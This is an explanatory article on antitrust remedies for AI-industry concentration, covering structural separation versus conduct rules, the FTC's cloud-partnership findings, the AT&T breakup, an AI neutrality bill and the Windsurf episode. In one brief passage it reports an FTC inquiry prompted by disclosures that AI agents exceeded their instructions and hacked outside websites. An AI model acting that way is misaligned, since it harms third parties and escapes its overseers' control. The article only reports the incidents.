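# Behavioral and structural antitrust remedies for concentration in the AI industry

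## The two kinds of remedy and the AI industry they would apply to

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits how companies may gain and use power over a market. Courts and governments have two broad kinds of remedy for a company with too much of that power. A structural remedy changes what the company owns, usually by making it sell a business. A conduct remedy, also called a behavioral remedy, requires or forbids certain actions without changing what the company owns. Lawyers have argued over which kind to use in oil, telephones and software, and they now argue over it in artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies design chips, rent out computing, build models and sell the finished products.

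A cloud company that rents computers to AI developers for training models, and also sells a model of its own, has a reason to treat those developers badly. It can help its own model by withholding its newest chips from them, charging them more or making them wait. Economists call this foreclosure, which means using control of an input to weaken rivals who need it. If the company also runs an online catalog of models and lists its own at the top, that is self-preferencing, which means that a platform favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it.

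A structural remedy would make the company sell the model business to a separate owner. Such a transfer, whether forced or agreed, is called a divestiture, and it would leave the cloud company with no model to favor. A conduct remedy would let the company keep both businesses under a nondiscrimination rule (or neutrality rule), which is a duty to serve similar customers, including its own divisions, on equal terms. The company would still have a motive to favor its own models, so someone would have to keep checking that it complies. Checking is difficult because the price the company charges its own model team is only an entry in its books, and "equal terms" has to cover waiting times, chip generations and engineers' help as well as price. Divestiture, however, may destroy economies of scope, the savings or quality gains from doing two activities inside one firm, such as designing a chip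 around the needs of the firm's own model team.

Some remedies are hard to classify as behavioral or structural. Compulsory licensing makes a firm license a patent, or perhaps a model, to its rivals. The firm still owns the asset but loses exclusive use of it, which may have been most of the asset's value. An order to share data has much the same effect. An interoperability rule, which requires a product to work with rivals' products, is clearly behavioral, though it can force a company to redesign what it sells. A court can also impose behavioral rules now and order a sale later if the rules fail. That gives the company a strong reason to comply, provided the order defines failure clearly enough for a judge to recognize it.

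### Three legal routes

In the United States, the classic route to a remedy is a monopolization suit under Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The plaintiff must show that the defendant holds monopoly power in a defined market and won or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than simply by selling something better, so size alone is not a violation. The judge considers remedies only after the plaintiff has proved this, and the remedy must address the violation. Many suits settle first, sometimes through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enters as a binding order and then supervises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can also sue over "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute.

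No court appears to have found an antitrust violation in AI chips, cloud computing or foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and able to support applications built by others. The rulings against Google concern search and online advertising. So no judge can yet order either kind of remedy for monopolizing those layers of the AI industry.

Merger review sets a lower bar, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, even if no company holds a monopoly yet. Companies must notify the agencies of certain large deals in advance, and the agencies can sue to block a deal or settle for a divestiture or promises about conduct. But merger review covers only deals, so it doesn't apply when a cloud company builds a model in-house, and it can miss purchases that look minor at the time. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between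 Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) traces Google's present models to its 2014 purchase of the laboratory DeepMind for a reported $500 million or more, and Amazon's AI chips to its 2015 purchase of Annapurna Labs for a reported $370 million.

Companies have also found ways to get much of a startup without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection, Amazon hired those of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. Each reportedly also paid to license the startup's technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and into the investments of Amazon and Google in the model developer Anthropic, but closed all three.

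Legislation and regulation can impose remedies without a violation. A legislature can impose a nondiscrimination rule on every company of a given type, or go further and impose structural separation, which bars a firm in one line of business from operating in another. Europe has so far used this approach to regulate conduct. The European Union puts special duties on large platforms that it designates as "gatekeepers", and *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that the two companies may be designated because of their cloud businesses. Britain's equivalent is "strategic market status". The British regulator proposed in October to give Microsoft that status in business software, which could lead to intervention in how it bundles products such as Excel, according to *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's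 business software grip* (Reuters, 2026). The United States has no comparable law. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for one covering AI because rules set in advance would work better than lawsuits afterwards.

### The four layers and who spans them

People in the industry describe an AI stack with four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each depends on the ones beneath it. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, an application passes the question to a model, which runs in a data center on specialized chips.

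Narechania and Sitaraman describe the bottom layer as extremely concentrated, with a few firms dominating the important steps. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, strengthens its position because it works only with Nvidia chips. The company estimated that four million developers were using CUDA in May 2023. A developer who moves to another chip has to rewrite code, even if the other chip is just as fast.

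Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Microsoft disputes that this means competition is weak. Its spokesman said that Google's cloud business was growing 63% a year while competing directly with Amazon, the largest provider (Feiner, 2026, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*).

Outside developers mostly use closed models through APIs, paid interfaces that connect their software to the models, so API spending gives a rough measure of each model company's market share. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a December 2025 analysis that put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27%, Google's at 21% and Meta's at 8%. The analysis is now a year old and came from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It also excludes consumer spending on chatbots, so it may understate OpenAI's share.

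Applications are the most crowded layer of the AI industry. About half of the startups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a startup investor, were building AI applications, most of them on another developer's foundation model.

One firm operating in two or more layers of a supply chain is an example of vertical integration. The three big cloud companies operate in all four:

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
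|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Alexa, shopping assistant |
| Google | Tensor Processing Units | Google Cloud | Gemini | AI answers in Search |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Its own, alongside OpenAI's | Copilot |

OpenAI and Anthropic build models and sell applications on top of them, but they have relied on the larger companies for cloud computing and chips. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

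Concentration within a layer and integration across layers are separate problems, but they are easily confused because they involve many of the same companies. If Google had to sell its Gemini models, it would lose its reason to favor Gemini over other models that run in its cloud. But there would still be three big cloud companies, and model developers would have the same few choices for computing, possibly at the same prices. Separating layers fixes only integration. Even a strict separation would leave Nvidia's position in chips mostly intact. Reducing concentration within a layer requires other remedies, such as splitting one cloud company into two competing ones or adopting rules that make it cheaper for customers to switch.

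### What the FTC found in the partnerships

The layers are more closely joined than ownership alone suggests, because the cloud companies have also tied themselves to model developers by contract. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about those contracts. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer written questions even without a particular enforcement case in mind. The answers came in through September 2024. By then or soon after, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

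The staff report, published in January 2025, is heavily redacted and often omits the name of the company a finding concerns, but it shows that the cloud companies received significant equity and a share of revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI reportedly capped Microsoft's profit at $92 billion. Some contracts also gave the cloud company consultation rights or exclusivity. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own API before releasing it on its partner's cloud.

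The developers committed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' clouds. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, and OpenAI committed unspecified billions to Microsoft. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It lowers the investor's risk, as one cloud company noted in an internal document, because if the developer failed, the company could still rent the data centers to others or use them itself.

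More than one contract also gave the investing cloud company access to the developer's models or related intellectual property, and sometimes the right to sell products based on it. At least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

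The staff raised three concerns about these terms. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit the computing power or engineering talent available to other developers. Spending commitments, exclusivity and software written for one company's chips could make it hard for a developer to leave its partner. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. The cloud companies could also use what they learned about their partners' models, customers and finances to build competing products.

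The evidence is most direct for the concern about information, because the staff had documents showing that sensitive data regularly reached at least one investor. The evidence on computing is thinner. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods, but a severe shortage could cause this without any intent to exclude anyone. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition outside the scope of their work.

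In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), then a Republican FTC commissioner, supported publishing the facts but objected to the section on competition, which he called speculation based on a quick study of three partnerships. But he also wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt that challenge.

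### What has happened since

Ferguson became chairman soon afterwards and kept open an investigation of Microsoft that the FTC had begun in 2024. The FTC is examining, among other things, whether Microsoft arranged its OpenAI investment to avoid antitrust review while gaining control over OpenAI's direction, according to Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025). The FTC sent its first demand for information to Microsoft. About a third of the questions concerned AI, and they reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, removing a potential competitor.

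In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's rivals, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, and it asked how Microsoft bundles AI into those products. Some months later, Feiner reported that the FTC had not filed a complaint and might not file one. The investigation is therefore at least as much about software licensing as about AI models, and a resulting remedy might not affect the OpenAI partnership.

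The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over dangers to consumers rather than market power. The inquiry came after companies disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that by mid-October the agency had subpoenaed records of such incidents from both companies.

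The partnerships have since become less exclusive and more widespread. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and held about 27% of the restructured company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few weeks later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. The partnerships that the FTC studied each paired a cloud company with a developer, but a cloud company may now hold stakes in two rival developers. Exclusive dealing is therefore less of a concern, though the flow of sensitive information may be a greater one.

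### Whether the market power will last

Much of the disagreement over remedies stems from different forecasts of how long a leading AI company will keep its lead. A breakup takes years and is hard to undo, so it makes little sense if the lead will be gone in eighteen months.

Those who expect the power to last point to cost. A foundation model is very expensive to train but cheap to run for one more customer, which favors companies that are already large. Some scholars think the model market has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training a leading model cost close to $1 billion and would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Spending on data centers is much larger, and very few companies could match it. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending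 spree* (October 2026), put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

Those who doubt it point to how quickly the leaders change. At the end of 2023 OpenAI received half of all API spending, but two years later it received 27% and trailed Anthropic. Prices are also falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close substitutes for closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed model by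 about three months.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer the first point by arguing that a market where the lead keeps changing hands may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader enjoys monopoly power for the months after a major release. A few months can be enough to ruin a startup that depends on the leader's model. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with a three-month lag, because an application developer squeezed by one supplier can switch to a slightly older model that is free to license, if the developer's customers will accept a Chinese one. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because Epoch AI's figure tracks the cost of matching a fixed level of performance, not the price of the newest model, and costs can fall steeply while margins stay high.

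The two sides also mostly draw on different layers of the industry, with the signs of churn coming from models and the signs of lasting power from chips and data centers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI with money and computing from Amazon and Google, so its rise did not displace the companies that supply computing. Open-weight models also need chips. On this evidence, a court or legislature would have more reason to expect lasting power in chips and cloud computing than in models.

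The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally skeptical of new competition rules for technology companies, argues that existing antitrust law is enough. Fast change in the model layer supports that position, because a case-by-case approach lets a court wait for proof of harm before it intervenes. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the basic structure of the supply chain is stable even as the technology changes, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves in both politics and the market.

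## The case for separating the layers

Structural separation, the strictest of the rules that Narechania and Sitaraman want to set in advance, would bar companies that rent out computing power from also building models or selling AI applications.

Narechania and Sitaraman start from the argument that when the few companies renting out computing also build models, they have a motive to foreclose rivals. Such a company can also copy what outsiders build. Their example is Amazon's DocumentDB, a database service launched in 2019 and based on the open-source database MongoDB.

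Proponents of separation consider lawsuits a poor answer, partly because the Supreme Court has narrowed the relevant law. In a 2009 case, *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court ruled against them because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, and so no duty to offer prices that would let them compete with its retail service. A cloud company could likewise charge a model developer high prices for computing while selling its own models cheaply. Lawsuits are also slow and deal with one company at a time, and the most likely private plaintiffs may depend on the defendant for computing.

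These arguments support having some rule in advance, but that could be a nondiscrimination rule. The argument for separation in particular is that it is easier to enforce. A nondiscrimination rule needs constant checking, and customers may be afraid to complain. To enforce a separation, a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider nondiscrimination rules second best on their own. They would still combine them with separation, because even a cloud company with no model of its own could refuse a customer or charge it a prohibitive price. They would leave chips and cloud together for now, since they see the benefits of combining those two layers as an open question.

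Khan (2019), who later chaired the FTC, sets out the wider theory in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. She studied separations in railroads, banking, television and telephones and found six recurring reasons for them. Lawmakers and regulators wanted to remove conflicts of interest, stop companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, make vital systems more resilient, promote diversity among producers, limit concentrated power, and have a rule that officials could administer. Under the first reason, a company's motive and ability to discriminate are enough to justify a ban, without proof that it has discriminated. Several of the other reasons have little to do with prices, so someone who accepts them could favor separation even if AI keeps getting cheaper.

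### The railroad model

Narechania and Sitaraman use the Hepburn Act of 1906 as their example. By 1900 a handful of railroads had captured the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and they would not give independent coal companies enough cars to get their coal to market. Congress responded with the "commodities clause", which barred a railroad from carrying goods across state lines if it had produced them or had "any interest direct or indirect" in them. Oil and gas companies kept pipelines out of the law, and several senators won an exemption for timber.

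The clause was harder to apply than it looks. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railroad could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before shipping it, and could own shares in a genuinely separate coal company. In 1915, in one of three later cases, the Court found that a coal company and its former parent railroad were not dealing at arm's length. The two shared directors and an office building, and the coal company's president was also the railroad's vice president. By the 1920s the test was whether the railroad controlled the coal company, which depends on the facts of each relationship. Khan notes that some observers doubted the law had worked because railroads continued to dominate coal, though they partly blamed schemes by J.P. Morgan and other banks.

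This history weakens the claim that separation is simple to enforce. It also resembles the situation in AI, where cloud companies hold minority or non-voting stakes in laboratories. A ban on majority ownership would miss those stakes, and a ban on control would lead to the same disputes as in the coal cases.

### Where to cut

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a draft bill to separate the layers. Companies that rent out computing or the tools for running software on it would have twelve months to stop offering AI models, AI applications and finished software that customers use over the internet. Companies in the two groups could not share directors or staff.

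The draft bill covers minority stakes by banning any "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. A non-voting stake could qualify if it came with sensitive information, as FTC staff found it did for at least one investor. The bill exempts private clouds, so a company such as Meta could keep building models in data centers it runs for its own use.

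The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options besides separating cloud from models. The government could make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, bar model companies from other AI markets such as applications, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. A narrower measure would only make cloud companies sell their stakes in outside laboratories.

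Google is a useful test of these proposals because it operates in all four layers and also owns part of Anthropic.

| Cut | What Google would have to give up | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud from models and applications | Google Cloud, or else Gemini and the products that use it | Gemini's place in Search, if Google keeps both |
| Cloud from the rest of the company | Google Cloud | Any favoritism toward Gemini in the cloud, if Gemini goes with it |
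| Models from applications | Gemini, or the consumer products that use it | Google Cloud's motive to favor Gemini, if Google keeps both |
| Chip designers from stakes in AI developers | Its Anthropic shares | Google's own chips, cloud, models and products |
| Cloud companies from stakes in outside laboratories | Its Anthropic shares | Google's own chips, cloud, models and products |

Google would probably respond to the first cut by keeping Gemini and Search and giving up its cloud business. If its chip designers went with the cloud business, Google would have to buy or rent chips for Gemini that it now designs in-house. Ramzanali's exemption would let Google keep the data centers it uses for itself. Google might comply by ceasing to rent out computing, which would leave outside developers with one fewer supplier. A law meant to help those developers would have to require Google to sell the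 cloud business to a company that would keep renting out computing.

Separating models from applications would affect other companies more than Google. OpenAI would have to give up either its models or ChatGPT. The ban on investments by chip designers fits Nvidia better, since it holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The AT&T breakup

The main precedent is the breakup of AT&T, whose telephone business was known as the Bell System. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), AT&T's local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the 1970s. AT&T had a similar share of long-distance service, and its subsidiary Western Electric made 82% of the country's telephone equipment.

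In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, alleging that it shut out rivals by refusing to connect competing long-distance carriers and other manufacturers' equipment to its local networks. The local companies also bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, regardless of what other suppliers offered.

William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division when the case ended, thought AT&T did this because regulators limited what it could earn on local calls, which gave it a reason to seek profits in adjacent markets where regulation was looser. Conduct rules would leave that reason in place, so Baxter's remedy was to confine the regulated monopoly to companies that had no other business to favor. Khan points out that this theory applies only to regulated industries. Nobody caps what Amazon or Google can charge for computing, so advocates of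 separating AI need another explanation for why a cloud company would drive away paying customers.

AT&T settled in January 1982, and the breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. The local companies became seven independent regional ones, while AT&T kept long-distance service, its research arm Bell Laboratories, and Western Electric. The consent decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service and from making equipment. It also required them to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to what AT&T received. The split had removed most of their reason to favor AT&T, but their networks were still built around AT&T's service.

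Judge Harold Greene then supervised the decree for twelve years, ruling on requests to loosen the limits as the market changed. He kept AT&T itself out of electronic publishing for seven years, fearing that it would give its own news and information priority over that of rival publishers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the decree and let the regional companies into long-distance service with the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator. The industry then consolidated as SBC, originally one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name, and Verizon, which had grown out of two others, bought the long-distance carrier MCI.

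### What happened to innovation

Many people feared in 1984 that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this by comparing patenting before and after the breakup in technologies where Bell had been active and in similar ones where it had not. Patenting by American inventors rose 19% more in Bell's fields, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

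Bell's patenting fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24%, but the number of its most important patents did not fall. Other companies more than made up the difference, and they explored a wider range of technical approaches. The breakup also opened the equipment market. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

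In an earlier case against AT&T, filed in 1949, the Justice Department asked a court to separate Western Electric from the company, but the Defense Department lobbied against a breakup. The 1956 settlement instead made AT&T license all its existing patents, 7,820 of them, for free and confined it to telecommunications. The working paper *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares how often other companies' later patents cited the freed patents with how often they cited similar patents that AT&T did not own. Citations to the freed patents rose 17% in the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies.

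None of the increase in innovation came in telecommunications equipment, the market at issue in the suit. Manufacturers could now use Bell's technology for free, but Bell's local companies still refused to connect telephones not made by Western Electric. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so free use of its patents was enough for newcomers to get started. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), likewise reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

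The two studies are the best evidence for separation, because they cover the same company under two different remedies. But they don't cleanly compare separation with conduct rules. The 1984 breakup came with equal-access duties, and patent data cannot show how much of the gain in innovation came from each. The 1956 decree did not require Bell to connect rivals' equipment, so its failure in telecommunications is weak evidence about how a well-enforced duty to do so would work. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the FCC had tried every conduct remedy available to it for more than sixty years before the breakup, and that innovation still rose after it.

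They also found that patenting in oil technologies rose about 15% after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, which makes it less likely that the AT&T result was a fluke. Still, AT&T is the only monopolist the United States has broken up under Section 2 in the past century. The lesson from 1956 carries over most easily to AI. If a cloud company had to license its models to everyone, a developer would still need that company's computers to run them.

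### Three objections

One objection is that separation destroys economies of scope, and the FCC's experience gives it some support. In 1971 the FCC ruled that telephone companies could offer data processing, then a new industry, only through a fully separate subsidiary. It accepted that this might waste spare capacity, because it considered the potential for abuse a greater danger. By the mid-1980s it had decided that its separation rules were depriving the public of efficiency and innovation, and in 1986 it switched to equal-access rules. A federal appeals court twice rejected the switch as poorly explained.

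Ramzanali replies that breaking up the big technology companies might make their shareholders richer, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. Khan cites a study in which companies spun off between 2001 and 2012 beat the market benchmark by 17.1% over the following 22 months. But spinoffs are usually voluntary, so their success is weak evidence about forced ones, and a higher share price does not mean that chips and models work better together. The records of Bell Laboratories and Anthropic are better replies. Anthropic has built leading models on computers rented from Amazon and Google, but both companies hold stakes in it, so its success doesn't show how well a laboratory would do with suppliers that had no share in its profits.

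A related worry is that a ban on stakes would cut off a major source of startup funding. Ramzanali reports that the three big cloud companies invest in startups at rates comparable to those of the largest venture capital firms. The loss would be somewhat smaller than it looks, because much of the money returns to the investors as payment for computing, and a cloud company could still offer a promising customer cheap computing or a loan without taking shares. Narechania and Sitaraman add that integration can also discourage investment, citing an economic model in which venture capitalists avoid startups that a dominant platform is likely to crush. This argument applies better to application startups than to laboratories that need billions of dollars for a single model, because few other investors can invest that much.

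AT&T's market concentrated again after the breakup, and critics conclude that the breakup achieved nothing lasting. But the mergers came after Congress had lifted the limits on the regional companies, and officials approved them. Khan concludes that a separation should last as long as the bottleneck does, and that someone has to keep checking whether the bottleneck still exists. The later mergers also don't undo the innovation that Watzinger and Schnitzer measured in the 1980s, and a remedy that works for a decade may be worth having. Even so, the history counts against any plan that relies on a single sale. Without a continuing ban on reentering the business and regulators willing to block mergers, a separated cloud company could buy or build another laboratory.

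### Whether AI has a dividing line

AT&T was relatively easy to divide because separate operating companies already provided local service under state regulators, while a different subsidiary ran long-distance service under federal regulators. The cloud businesses also have some formal separation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google report cloud revenue separately, and the heads of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses have the title of chief executive. But Google's data centers serve its own products as well as its cloud customers, so someone would have to decide which buildings and chips went with which company.

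The products are harder to sort, since Amazon's cloud listed 356 of them in 2025 and Microsoft's more than 300. Ramzanali concedes that nobody can yet separate basic computing from the tools sold with it, and so puts both on the same side of the line. The draft bill's ban also covers any business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model. Read literally, that would stop a cloud company from offering other developers' models in its catalog, although doing so creates little conflict of interest once the company has no model of its own.

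The FCC had the same trouble separating communications from data processing. Its first line failed because some services did both. In 1980 it drew a new one between "basic" transmission and "enhanced" services such as email. Khan sees such revision as a normal part of running a separation, and Ramzanali would have an agency decide which cloud products fall on which side. This approach is workable, but it brings back some of the case-by-case judgment that a ban was supposed to avoid.

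A line between models and applications would be even harder to maintain than one between cloud services and models. A chatbot is a model with an interface, and developers keep training models to perform more functions, such as searching the web and writing code. Renting out computers and training models, by contrast, are different activities even when one company does both.

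## The case for rules of conduct

Supporters of conduct rules would let a model company keep its applications but forbid it to use its model against other companies' applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, write that the problem starts when a company uses its platform to hold back startups that depend on it, not when it builds applications. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 rules against internet providers blocking or slowing websites. Ramzanali also drafted the bill to separate cloud computing from models, so a person can favor separation in one layer and conduct rules in another.

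Supporters of conduct rules want to keep any benefits consumers get from integration, such as a coding tool and a model that one team designs together. They also expect these rules to take effect sooner than a breakup, and officials can loosen or tighten them as the market changes.

Integrated companies don't always shut rivals out, which is another reason to target abusive conduct rather than integration itself. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, yet in March 2026 it made Anthropic's Claude a selectable model in its Copilot products for office work.

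### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan published a draft statute in January 2026. Its central clause copies the Communications Act of 1934, which barred telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination among customers. The draft would bind anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, and any company that controls the provider, regardless of size or market share. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have applied only to platforms that the FTC and the Justice Department had designated.

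The draft's definition of a foundation model covers any component that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a spam filter. Unless Congress narrowed the definition, small software companies would have duties meant for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The main duty is to treat "similarly situated" customers alike:

- **Price** includes fees, discounts and free trials.
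- **Speed** includes latency, the delay before a model responds, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send.
- **Quality** includes reliability and access to the newest version of a model.

The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in count as customers. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Under the draft, OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than it gives other legal startups in the same position.

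The draft also bans some practices outright. A provider could not bundle its model with a product the customer doesn't need, steer scarce computing to its affiliates, or charge customers for switching models or using several at once. It also could not use confidential information from a customer's application to build a competing one.

Several exceptions limit these duties. A provider could charge more for a faster tier of service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably. It could refuse customers that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on sanctions and national security lists, and it could comply with court orders. Ramzanali and Rajan also mean to let providers act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats, but their clause needs redrafting because its literal wording only excuses providers from having to guard against those things.

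Much would depend on how "similarly situated" is defined. A volume discount can be fair, because a startup that sends a thousand requests a day costs more to serve per request than one that sends a billion. But the provider's own application may send more requests than any outside customer, so a discount for the largest users could favor that application even if the terms don't mention it.

Congress, the FTC or a court could impose the rule. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer Congress, because lawsuits would proceed one company at a time and an FTC regulation would be challenged in court. They leave open which agency would enforce the law and whether injured companies could sue.

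Europe already has a conduct law for gatekeepers, the Digital Markets Act. In June, the European Commission announced its preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the law (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It had not made that position final by December 6 (Pritchard, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, 2026). The Commission decided in the spring not to extend the law to generative AI services, though it may adjust the duties for cloud companies (Perkins Coie, *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*).

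### The Windsurf case

The main example in the neutrality proposal is Windsurf, a startup whose coding agent writes and reviews software. Windsurf offered models from several companies, but its default was based on Claude. By April 2025 it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that they had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Some of Windsurf's users left for competing products.

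An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, was more direct at a conference two days after the notice, saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Ramzanali and Rajan see a further motive in Anthropic's sale of its own coding agent, Claude Code. They describe the episode as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" on a customer that had become a competitor, and say their rule would have forbidden it.

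Kaplan's explanation fits the facts better than a wish to protect Claude Code does. Anthropic kept selling model access to other coding agents that compete with Claude Code, including Cursor. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf also fell through, and by November 2025 Windsurf had a different owner and was offering Claude models. In January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had curtailed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. Like OpenAI, xAI develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

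A model company may have a legitimate reason to be wary of customers that are rivals or may soon join one. FTC staff found that at least one cloud investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and a rival could try the same through an API. The draft statute has no exception for this concern, so a judge would have to decide whether a startup about to join OpenAI was "similarly situated" to one that was not.

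The Windsurf episode shows that a supplier can do damage quickly even when substitutes exist, since the startup still had many other models to offer. The episode is weak evidence of monopoly, but the neutrality rule would not require proof of one.

### When degrading rivals pays

Anthropic cut Windsurf off openly, but a provider can also hurt a rival quietly by giving it slower or less reliable service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when this is profitable. In it, one company sells both access to its AI model and an application built on it. The company chooses the quality of service, from 0 to 1, for its own application and for each rival's, and consumers then choose among the applications.

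Worse service for rivals pushes some of their users toward the provider's application. It also discourages developers from buying access, which costs the provider API revenue. The provider gives rivals worse service than its own application when

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How much of an application's quality comes from the model's service, as opposed to the developer's own work | 0.6 |
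| m | The provider's profit margin on its own application | 1.5 |
| s_U | The market share of the provider's application | 0.4 |
| s | The market share of each rival application | 0.1 |
| p | The price a rival pays for API access | 0.2 |
| ρ | The probability that a rival enters the market and buys access | 0.775 |
| η | The percentage rise in that probability when service quality rises by 1% | 0.6 |
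| q | The quality of service that rivals get | To be found |
| γ | How steeply the provider's costs rise with quality | 0.3 |

The left side is what the provider's application gains from a wider gap in quality. The term (1 − s_U) reflects better service for its own users, and s reflects users it takes from a rival. The right side is the API revenue the provider would earn by serving rivals better.

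The values in the table are invented, and the example holds shares, margin and the entry response fixed. The provider improves service to its own application until the extra cost, γ times quality, equals the extra profit, α · m · s_U · (1 − s_U). That profit is 0.216, and dividing it by 0.3 gives a quality of 0.72. Improving service to each rival earns the provider an extra 0.093/q in API revenue, minus 0.036 for the users its own application would lose. Setting this net benefit equal to the extra cost, 0.3q, gives a quality of 0.50. The inequality holds because its left side is 0.252 and its right side is 0.186.

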